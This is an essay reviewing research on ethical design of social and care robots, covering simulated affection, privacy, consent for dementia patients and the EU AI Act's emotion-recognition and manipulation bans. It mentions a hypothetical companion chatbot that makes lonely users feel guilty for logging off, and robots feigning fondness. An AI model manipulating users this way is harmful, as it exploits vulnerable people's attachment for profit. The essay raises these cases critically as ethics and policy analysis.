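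Yamada and colleagues (2023) observed something similar in children, who could progress from approaching a robot to mild abuse, then physical abuse, then serious abuse. The presence and encouragement of other children drove the escalation, though most children went no further than mild abuse. The study is good evidence that children copy each other in mistreating robots, but not that they go on to mistreat animals or people. Boch and Thomas leave open whether hitting a robot encourages aggression or provides a harmless outlet.

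### Three dimensions of ethical design

Boch and Thomas build their proposals on the EU's principles for trustworthy AI and arrange them under three dimensions:

- **Personalisation:** Users choose the robot's appearance, name and responses, and a range of users take part in the design from the start. Designers also develop guidelines for different ages and abilities to reduce the risk of deception.
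- **Transparency:** The robot states its limits in simple words and repeats them regularly. It tells users that it has no emotional abilities beyond its programming, and what triggers its emotional expressions.
- **Safeguards:** Designers limit emotional displays and the length of interactions, refer people at high risk to human support, and quickly disable any function that proves harmful.

This advice is more specific than the general frameworks Boch criticises in her dissertation. However, the same paper contains recommendations for making robots likeable and engaging, and the two sets of advice often conflict.

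| To make the robot engaging | To protect the user |
|---|---|
| Display feelings and social support | Limit displays of emotion and support |
| Demonstrate autonomy and animacy | Label the robot clearly as technology |
| Keep up two-way conversation | Enforce maximum interaction periods |
| Consider feminised designs for social tasks | Develop non-gendered robots |

Boch and Thomas say that ethical considerations should inform the first list, which suggests that the protections take priority. They give no measure of how much emotion is too much. A time limit could vary with the user's age, cognitive abilities and feedback, but they suggest no figures.

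### A robot that acts fond of a lonely user

Suppose a man lives alone with a companion robot that greets him every evening, tells him it missed him and keeps him company while he eats. He feels better for it. Boch and Thomas's recommendations cover most of this case, though they do not discuss it specifically.

They would allow the greeting, since greetings on a user's return are among the options they want people to have. "I missed you" is harder to defend, because the robot would also have to tell him regularly that it has no feelings beyond its programming. It would have to limit its affection, help him call his family and perhaps end the conversation after a set time. These restrictions would affect him more than a user with a busy social life, because he has less to replace the robot with. If he also has an anxious attachment style, personalisation would give him more of the greetings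 he craves, while the safeguards would limit them.

A stricter view is that the robot should not pretend at all. In *We mustn't let AI hack our empathy circuits*, Suleyman wants developers to remove the illusion of consciousness from their products, and AI systems to keep dispelling any impression that they are sentient. Sætra (2021) argues in *Social robot deception and the culture of trust* that deceptive robots could, over time, weaken the trust on which human cooperation depends, which would be a reason to object even if the man himself benefits. That is possible, but the effect would have to spread from one man's evenings with a robot to a whole society, and people have long lived with flattering advertisements and talking toys. Turkle's concern about authenticity doesn't depend on a wider social effect. If affection matters because somebody feels it, the man is missing something even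 if he is content.

Shim and Arkin (2016) argue that robots should deceive people when it benefits the person deceived, and they tested the idea in a study with elderly participants. Neuroscience News' *Robot Deception* describes a survey of almost 500 people that offers them some support. Participants disapproved most of hidden deceptions, such as a cleaning robot that secretly films, and looked more favourably on lies that spare a patient emotional pain. Feigned fondness matches neither example, because the robot misrepresents its own feelings rather than the outside world, and it may conceal nothing else. Their view is weakest on who decides what counts as a benefit, since a company that makes money from how the man spends his evenings is a poor judge of whether he should spend them differently.

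Boch's position is closer to the permissive one, with conditions. She and Thomas reject "premature bans" and want safeguards and more evidence. In her post for Women in AI, Boch writes that if research shows social robots make lonely older adults feel more connected, her team could recommend them for elder care, with safeguards against over-reliance. So she does not treat simulated affection as wrong in itself. She has also written specifically about deception in *The Engineered Illusion* (2025), and about one-sided bonds in the encyclopedia entry *AI and Parasocial Relationships* (2026). The conditions above come from the joint paper and the post, so they should not be attributed to these two works.

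Telling the man the truth may not be enough to protect him. AI Laws' *The Illusion of Sentience* argues that transparency is not enough to deal with human-like AI, and the research Boch and Thomas cite suggests the same. Darling's participants hesitated to hit a toy, and van Maris's found a robot pleasant even though they perceived it as deceptive. A reminder could correct the man's belief about the robot without changing his attachment to it. In that case, the limits on use and the calls to his family would have to provide most of his protection.

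Babel and colleagues suggest a useful test of whether a human-like feature is functionally necessary, socially appropriate and ethically permissible. A robot that reminds the man to take his pills doesn't need to say that it missed him. Expressing fondness may be the whole purpose of a companion robot, but that is an assumption until somebody compares the robot with an equally attentive one that doesn't claim to feel anything.

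Boch and Thomas call for randomised trials with long follow-ups, which could make that comparison. Researchers could give some people the fond robot and others the plain one, then measure loneliness, contact with friends and distress when the robot is taken away. If the plain robot worked as well, there would be little reason to keep the pretence. If the fond one worked better and did no measurable harm, Boch would have the evidence she asks for, but Turkle could still object that the robot had not really missed its user.

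## Privacy, consent and regulation

A robot that keeps a lonely man company at dinner also records what he says, and he may tell it more if it seems fond of him. Boch addresses this most directly in her work on health care, where the data are sensitive and patients may come to depend on the machine.

*Beyond the Metal Flesh* (Boch, Ryan and colleagues, 2023) assesses care robots, a type of social robot that assists or sometimes replaces human caregivers. It combines the traditional principles of medical ethics (doing good, avoiding harm, autonomy and justice) with explainability, a principle from AI ethics. Burger and Boch (2023), in *Minds and Machines*, apply similar principles to AI that helps diagnose or treat mental illness. IEAI also lists a 2023 workshop paper, *We Care (Robots)*, on the ethics of social robots in health care.

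### What the machines record

Boch and colleagues give the example of a home robot that makes sure a patient takes their medicine and calls for help after a fall. To notice a fall, it has to track the patient's position constantly. The patient may understand the robot's tasks without realising that they require constant tracking, and owners tend to forget that a robot keeps collecting data while they interact with it.

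The paper adopts four kinds of privacy from research by Lutz and colleagues. Informational privacy concerns who can access the data. Physical privacy suffers when a robot enters a bedroom or comes too close. Psychological privacy suffers when people think or act less freely because they feel watched. Social privacy suffers when people confide in a machine because they have grown fond of it. Boch and colleagues recommend encryption among other remedies, but it protects only informational privacy, since a patient could still feel watched in the bathroom by a robot with perfect encryption.

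Boch and colleagues also recommend that developers collect only the data the robot needs and have it signal when it is recording. They think patients should learn which data would improve their care, and decide what to share with relatives, staff and companies. They also consider federated learning, in which a company sends a model to each robot and the model learns there, so the patient's data never go to a central server. They advise caution because this can make a model less accurate and harder to inspect, and it brings its own security problems.

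Mental health care involves even more sensitive material, including private conversations, text messages and medical records. Burger and Boch fear that misuse could lead to discrimination or stigma. They also say that using diagnostic tools for workplace surveillance would clearly violate the duty to do no harm.

Their brief gives figures that can be used to estimate how much harm this could do, although they don't make the calculation. They put the prevalence of schizophrenia at about 1 per cent and cite models that tell patients from healthy people with over 90 per cent accuracy. If an employer screened 10,000 people with a tool that was right 90 per cent of the time for both groups, the tool would flag 90 of the 100 people with schizophrenia and 990 of the 9,900 without it. Only about 8 per cent of those flagged would have the illness, and the employer would have a false psychiatric label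 for the other 990 people.

### Dependence and human control

Boch and colleagues distinguish independence, which they define as managing tasks without another person's help, from autonomy, which means making free and informed decisions. A robot can increase independence while reducing autonomy. For example, a patient who can live at home thanks to a robot may become so attached to it that they refuse to give it up, even if it no longer benefits their health or it threatens their privacy. Taking it away could then cause distress.

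Their main safeguard is that a human should always be able to stop, reverse or refuse to carry out a robot's decisions. Burger and Boch similarly hold that AI is not ready to decide alone and should assist professionals. But the risks they list include automation bias, the habit of relying on a machine's cues instead of looking for information. A nurse who trusts the robot is unlikely to override it, so the safeguard may be least effective in the busiest workplaces.

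The two works make these main recommendations:

| Concern | Recommendation | Who would have to act |
|---|---|---|
| Privacy | Collect less data, signal recording, encrypt and anonymise | Developers and operators |
| Consent | Adapt explanations, check understanding, allow withdrawal at any time | Care providers |
| Dependence | Study one-sided bonds and settle accountability before wide adoption | Researchers and regulators |
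| Oversight | Keep every robot decision reversible by a human | Developers and care staff |
| Mental health tools | Build in ethics from the start and seek patients' feedback early | Developers and therapists |

The last column is partly an inference. For instance, Boch and colleagues say that "guidance should be developed" on when and how to obtain consent, but don't say who should develop it. A hospital that bought a robot now would have to write its own guidance.

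### Can a patient with dementia consent?

Boch and colleagues give a general rule that the patient must consent, or the family must if the patient cannot give informed consent. Although they don't discuss this exact case, the rule would apply to a care home that wants to give a woman with dementia a robot that watches her face, listens to her voice and alerts staff when she seems low. A participant in *Human-Centered Reflections on Care Robots* (2026), a study of caregivers' views, said much the same about robots that help patients in bed.

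A diagnosis alone doesn't determine whether a patient can consent to emotional AI. Doctors commonly ask whether the patient can understand the information, remember it long enough to decide, weigh it up and communicate a choice. The same patient may be able to do this in the morning but not in the evening. Boch and colleagues want providers to confirm understanding through questions or tests, so a nurse might tell a patient that the machine watches her face and reports when she looks sad, then ask her to explain this in her own words. If she can, and she agrees to its use, she has consented.

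A patient's consent to using a robot may not last. Boch and colleagues recommend "dynamic consent", which gives patients continuing access to information about the robot, and they want patients to be able to stop using it at any point. Both protections work poorly for a patient who has forgotten that she agreed. Staff would have to ask for her consent again, perhaps every week, and stop relying on her first answer once she can no longer follow the explanation.

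At that point the decision passes to the family, but their permission is not the same as her consent. In many countries relatives have no automatic legal power to decide for an adult. They also have their own interests. A daughter who lives far away, for example, may want daily mood reports more than her mother would. Boch and colleagues do not say which relative should decide or what happens if relatives disagree. The family should probably ask what she would have wanted. If she covers the camera or becomes upset, staff should switch the robot off even if the family has agreed to its use. This fits the paper's advice that robots take account of a patient's negative feedback, "spoken or perceived".

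That advice creates a difficulty, because a robot can notice that monitoring upsets a patient only by monitoring her. Boch and colleagues ask developers to minimise data collection and also to build robots that detect signs of mental distress, but they don't say how to reconcile the two. In this case a nurse could watch for distress during the first weeks, and the care home could ask about mood monitoring separately from fall detection, so that the patient could refuse one and keep the other.

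### The rules in the EU AI Act

Both works appeared before the EU AI Act was final. The Act counts a system as emotion recognition only if it uses biometric data, meaning personal data produced by technical processing of someone's physical, physiological or behavioural characteristics, such as their face, voice or way of walking. The recitals, which explain the Act's purpose, exclude physical states such as pain and tiredness, so software that detects a drowsy driver is not emotion recognition. Software that registers a smile is also excluded unless it infers that the person is happy.

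Article 5 of the EU AI Act prohibits AI systems that infer emotions in workplaces and educational institutions, except for medical or safety reasons. The workplace ban also covers recruitment and probation, according to HCAMag's *EU's new AI Act restricts emotion recognition systems in workplaces*. The ban is based partly on doubts about the technology's reliability. Technology's Legal Edge's *EU AI Act Spotlight on Emotional Recognition Systems in the Workplace* (2025) quotes the Act's statement that emotional expression varies across cultures and situations and even within one person. The Act also cites the imbalance of power at work and in education, and it makes no exception for employees who consent.

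Outside those settings, emotion recognition is legal but classed as high-risk. Providers must manage risks, document the system, control the quality of its data and make human oversight possible. Whoever uses the system must inform the people exposed to it, except in some lawful uses for detecting crime. This duty doesn't include getting their consent, although data protection law may separately require it.

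A further ban, on harmful manipulation, does not depend on biometric data. It applies when four conditions hold together:

1. The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
2. These materially distort people's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision.
3. People therefore make a decision that they would not otherwise have made.
4. The decision causes significant harm, or is reasonably likely to.

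A related ban covers systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability, or social or economic situation. This ban does not require deception, but it also requires significant harm. Lawful psychological treatment is still allowed, for example with the explicit consent of patients or their legal representatives.

The EU changed the AI Act's timetable in July 2026 through Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, and Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) marks the changes in the text of the Act. The National Law Review reports that high-risk duties for the uses listed in Annex III, which include emotion recognition, moved from August 2026 to December 2027. The date for the duty to inform did not change, according to COBALT's *Digital Omnibus on AI*. An independent guide also called *Digital Omnibus on AI* notes that the amendment did not roll back anything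 already in force, so the workplace ban still applies.

| Rule | Original start | Start after the 2026 amendment |
|---|---|---|
| Bans on harmful manipulation and on emotion recognition at work and in education | 2 February 2025 | Unchanged |
| Duty to inform people exposed to emotion recognition | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |
| High-risk duties for emotion recognition elsewhere | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
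| High-risk duties for AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

The care home must already tell the woman and her visitors that the robot reads emotions, but the robot's maker has another year or more before the high-risk duties apply. The workplace ban protects the staff but not the patient, so the home would normally break the law if it used the same camera to score the nurses' moods.

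### Emotion without biometrics

The EU AI Act defines emotion recognition systems by the kind of data they use. An employer's software that infers stress from the rhythm of someone's typing uses a behavioural characteristic and falls under the Act's ban. Software that infers stress from the words the person typed does not use biometric data, even though an email may reveal far more than a keystroke. Article 5's ban on inferring emotions doesn't contain the word "biometric", but the European Commission interprets it in its guidelines as limited to biometric data, HCAMag reports. The guidelines are not binding, as Marassi notes in *The Prohibition of AI Emotion Recognition Technologies in the Workplace* (2025), so a court could interpret the ban more broadly.

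Burger and Boch discuss Woebot, Tess and Wysa, chatbots that support people with depression. A chatbot that works only from a user's messages can infer that the user is desperate without counting as an emotion recognition system. The specific duty to tell people that a system is reading their emotions then does not apply. Its provider must still make clear that users are dealing with a machine, unless this is obvious, and data protection law still applies.

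The manipulation ban could fill part of this gap. For example, a companion chatbot might make a lonely user feel guilty for logging off so that they keep paying for it. The technique may well be manipulative and may well change what the user does, but it is much harder to say whether the harm is significant. The price of one month's subscription probably isn't significant harm, though a year of compulsive use and lost friendships might be. The recitals say that harm can accumulate over time and affect psychological health, but they give no scale for measuring it.

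### Boch on undefined harm

In her dissertation, Boch criticises the UNESCO and World Health Organization texts for leaving psychological harm undefined. She makes the same criticism of the Act, which mentions AI's potential to manipulate behaviour subconsciously. She adds that none of the three explains how to measure psychological effects and deal with them. In her view, this makes psychological findings hard to turn into workable policy.

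She is right about the Act, but some of the measures it needs already exist. Psychologists have questionnaires for depression, loneliness and anxiety. Burger and Boch cite a trial that used one of them, the PHQ-9, and found that students' depression eased within 16 weeks of using a self-help chatbot. A regulator could use the same questionnaire to look for harm. Nobody has settled how large a change counts as harm, over what period, compared with what, or how to show that the chatbot caused it. A user whose depression worsens may have turned to the chatbot because they were already getting worse.

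Lawmakers also have a reason to leave harm undefined. If the Act set a score, companies could design products to stay just below it, and harms that the questionnaire did not measure would become legal. Courts already decide cases of psychological injury using expert evidence and no fixed number. Technical standards seem a better place for the detail because experts can revise them more easily than a law. Boch and colleagues recommend something like this in the care robot paper, with certification, standards and internal audits alongside regulation.

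The dissertation describes two ways of using psychology to develop ethical guidelines. The deductive approach starts with an accepted principle and works out what it requires of a technology. The care robot paper, for example, starts with autonomy, draws on research suggesting that attachment can distort a patient's choices, and concludes that patients need to be able to stop using the robot. The inductive approach derives guidelines from observed effects. Boch's example is her paper with Thomas, which develops ethical considerations about deception and attachment from studies of how social robots affect people. A chapter on video games that Boch co-wrote uses both approaches, first setting out principles and then refining them in light of effects such as addiction.

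Combining the two routes is sensible because neither is enough alone. The inductive route needs a principle, since the finding that people become attached to robots does not show that attachment is bad, and the principle of autonomy doesn't determine how much attachment is too much. But Boch's description of the methodology as "reproducible" is optimistic. The care robot paper was not a systematic review, as its authors acknowledge, and another team could use the same method, pick different studies and arrive at different guidelines.

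PSAIS, the psychological impact assessment that Boch leads at IEAI, addresses the problem of measurement more directly. Its subtitle, "Defining the Evaluation Scope", suggests that assessors should decide which effects to cover before anyone sets limits. For the chatbot that discourages its user from logging off, the scope might include mood, sleep, spending and time with friends. An assessment that covered only mood could miss the harm, since the user may feel better in the chatbot's company. Even with a complete list of effects, a regulator would not know when to intervene. For that, PSAIS or a successor would have to add thresholds and test them in different cultures.

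### Too narrow or too broad?

Boch appears to have published no statement on the emotion recognition ban. The closest she comes is the objection in the 2023 brief to using diagnostic tools for workplace surveillance, which concerns diagnosis rather than emotion recognition in general.

The argument that the ban is too narrow begins with doubts about the science behind emotion recognition. Vidushi Marda and Ella Jakubowska, of the rights groups ARTICLE 19 and EDRi respectively, wanted the EU to ban the technology altogether. They were responding to the draft Act, which classed most uses as low-risk, and argued that allowing the technology on the European market would legitimise its flawed assumptions. The final Act is stricter, but part of their objection still applies. If a face is an unreliable guide to feelings in an office, it is no more reliable in a shop or at a border, where people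 may have just as little power to refuse. The ban also omits text, so an employer who may not analyse a worker's voice can still try to infer the worker's mood from their emails.

Opponents of the ban can point to uses that employees might want. An autistic worker might like software that helps them read colleagues' faces, and somebody under strain might choose a stress tracker that their employer pays for. The medical exception may cover some of these tools, but an employee's consent does not make the others legal. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues more broadly that the Act overregulates and demands too much of high-risk systems, and that the 2026 amendment mostly gained time. She does not target the emotion ban, so her argument supports this case only in a general way.

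Uncertainty about the ban's scope makes matters worse for both sides. The Dutch data protection authority asked for public comments on the ban in 2024, and Werner (2025), in *Dutch Regulators Call for Clarity on AI Emotion Recognition Ban*, reports on the authority's summary of the replies.

Much of the disagreement is about consent. The EU's workplace ban applies even when employees agree to monitoring, on the assumption that they can't freely refuse an employer. Boch and colleagues put consent at the centre of care, but a patient who depends on a care home may be no freer to refuse than an employee is. The EU's reasoning, if sound, therefore gives some reason to doubt consent in care homes too. However, mood monitoring in care can serve the patient's own health, while at work it mostly serves the employer. That difference supports different rules only as long as the care home uses the readings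 for the patient's benefit.

Boch's proposals would most strongly support the argument that the ban is too narrow, at least for text. An assessment of psychological effects would examine what a system does to its users, whatever sensor it uses, so it would treat a chatbot that reads messages the same way as a robot that reads faces. It could also provide the measure of harm that the manipulation ban lacks. The proposals would give more limited support to the argument that the ban is too broad, since the maker of a voluntary stress tracker could use them to show that the tracker does no harm and deserves an exception.

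Studies of psychological harm would do little to settle the debate over a total ban. Marda and Jakubowska object to the assumptions behind the technology, so a study that found no such harm would not answer them. It also would not help a job applicant whom software wrongly scored as hostile, because the applicant may not have suffered psychologically.
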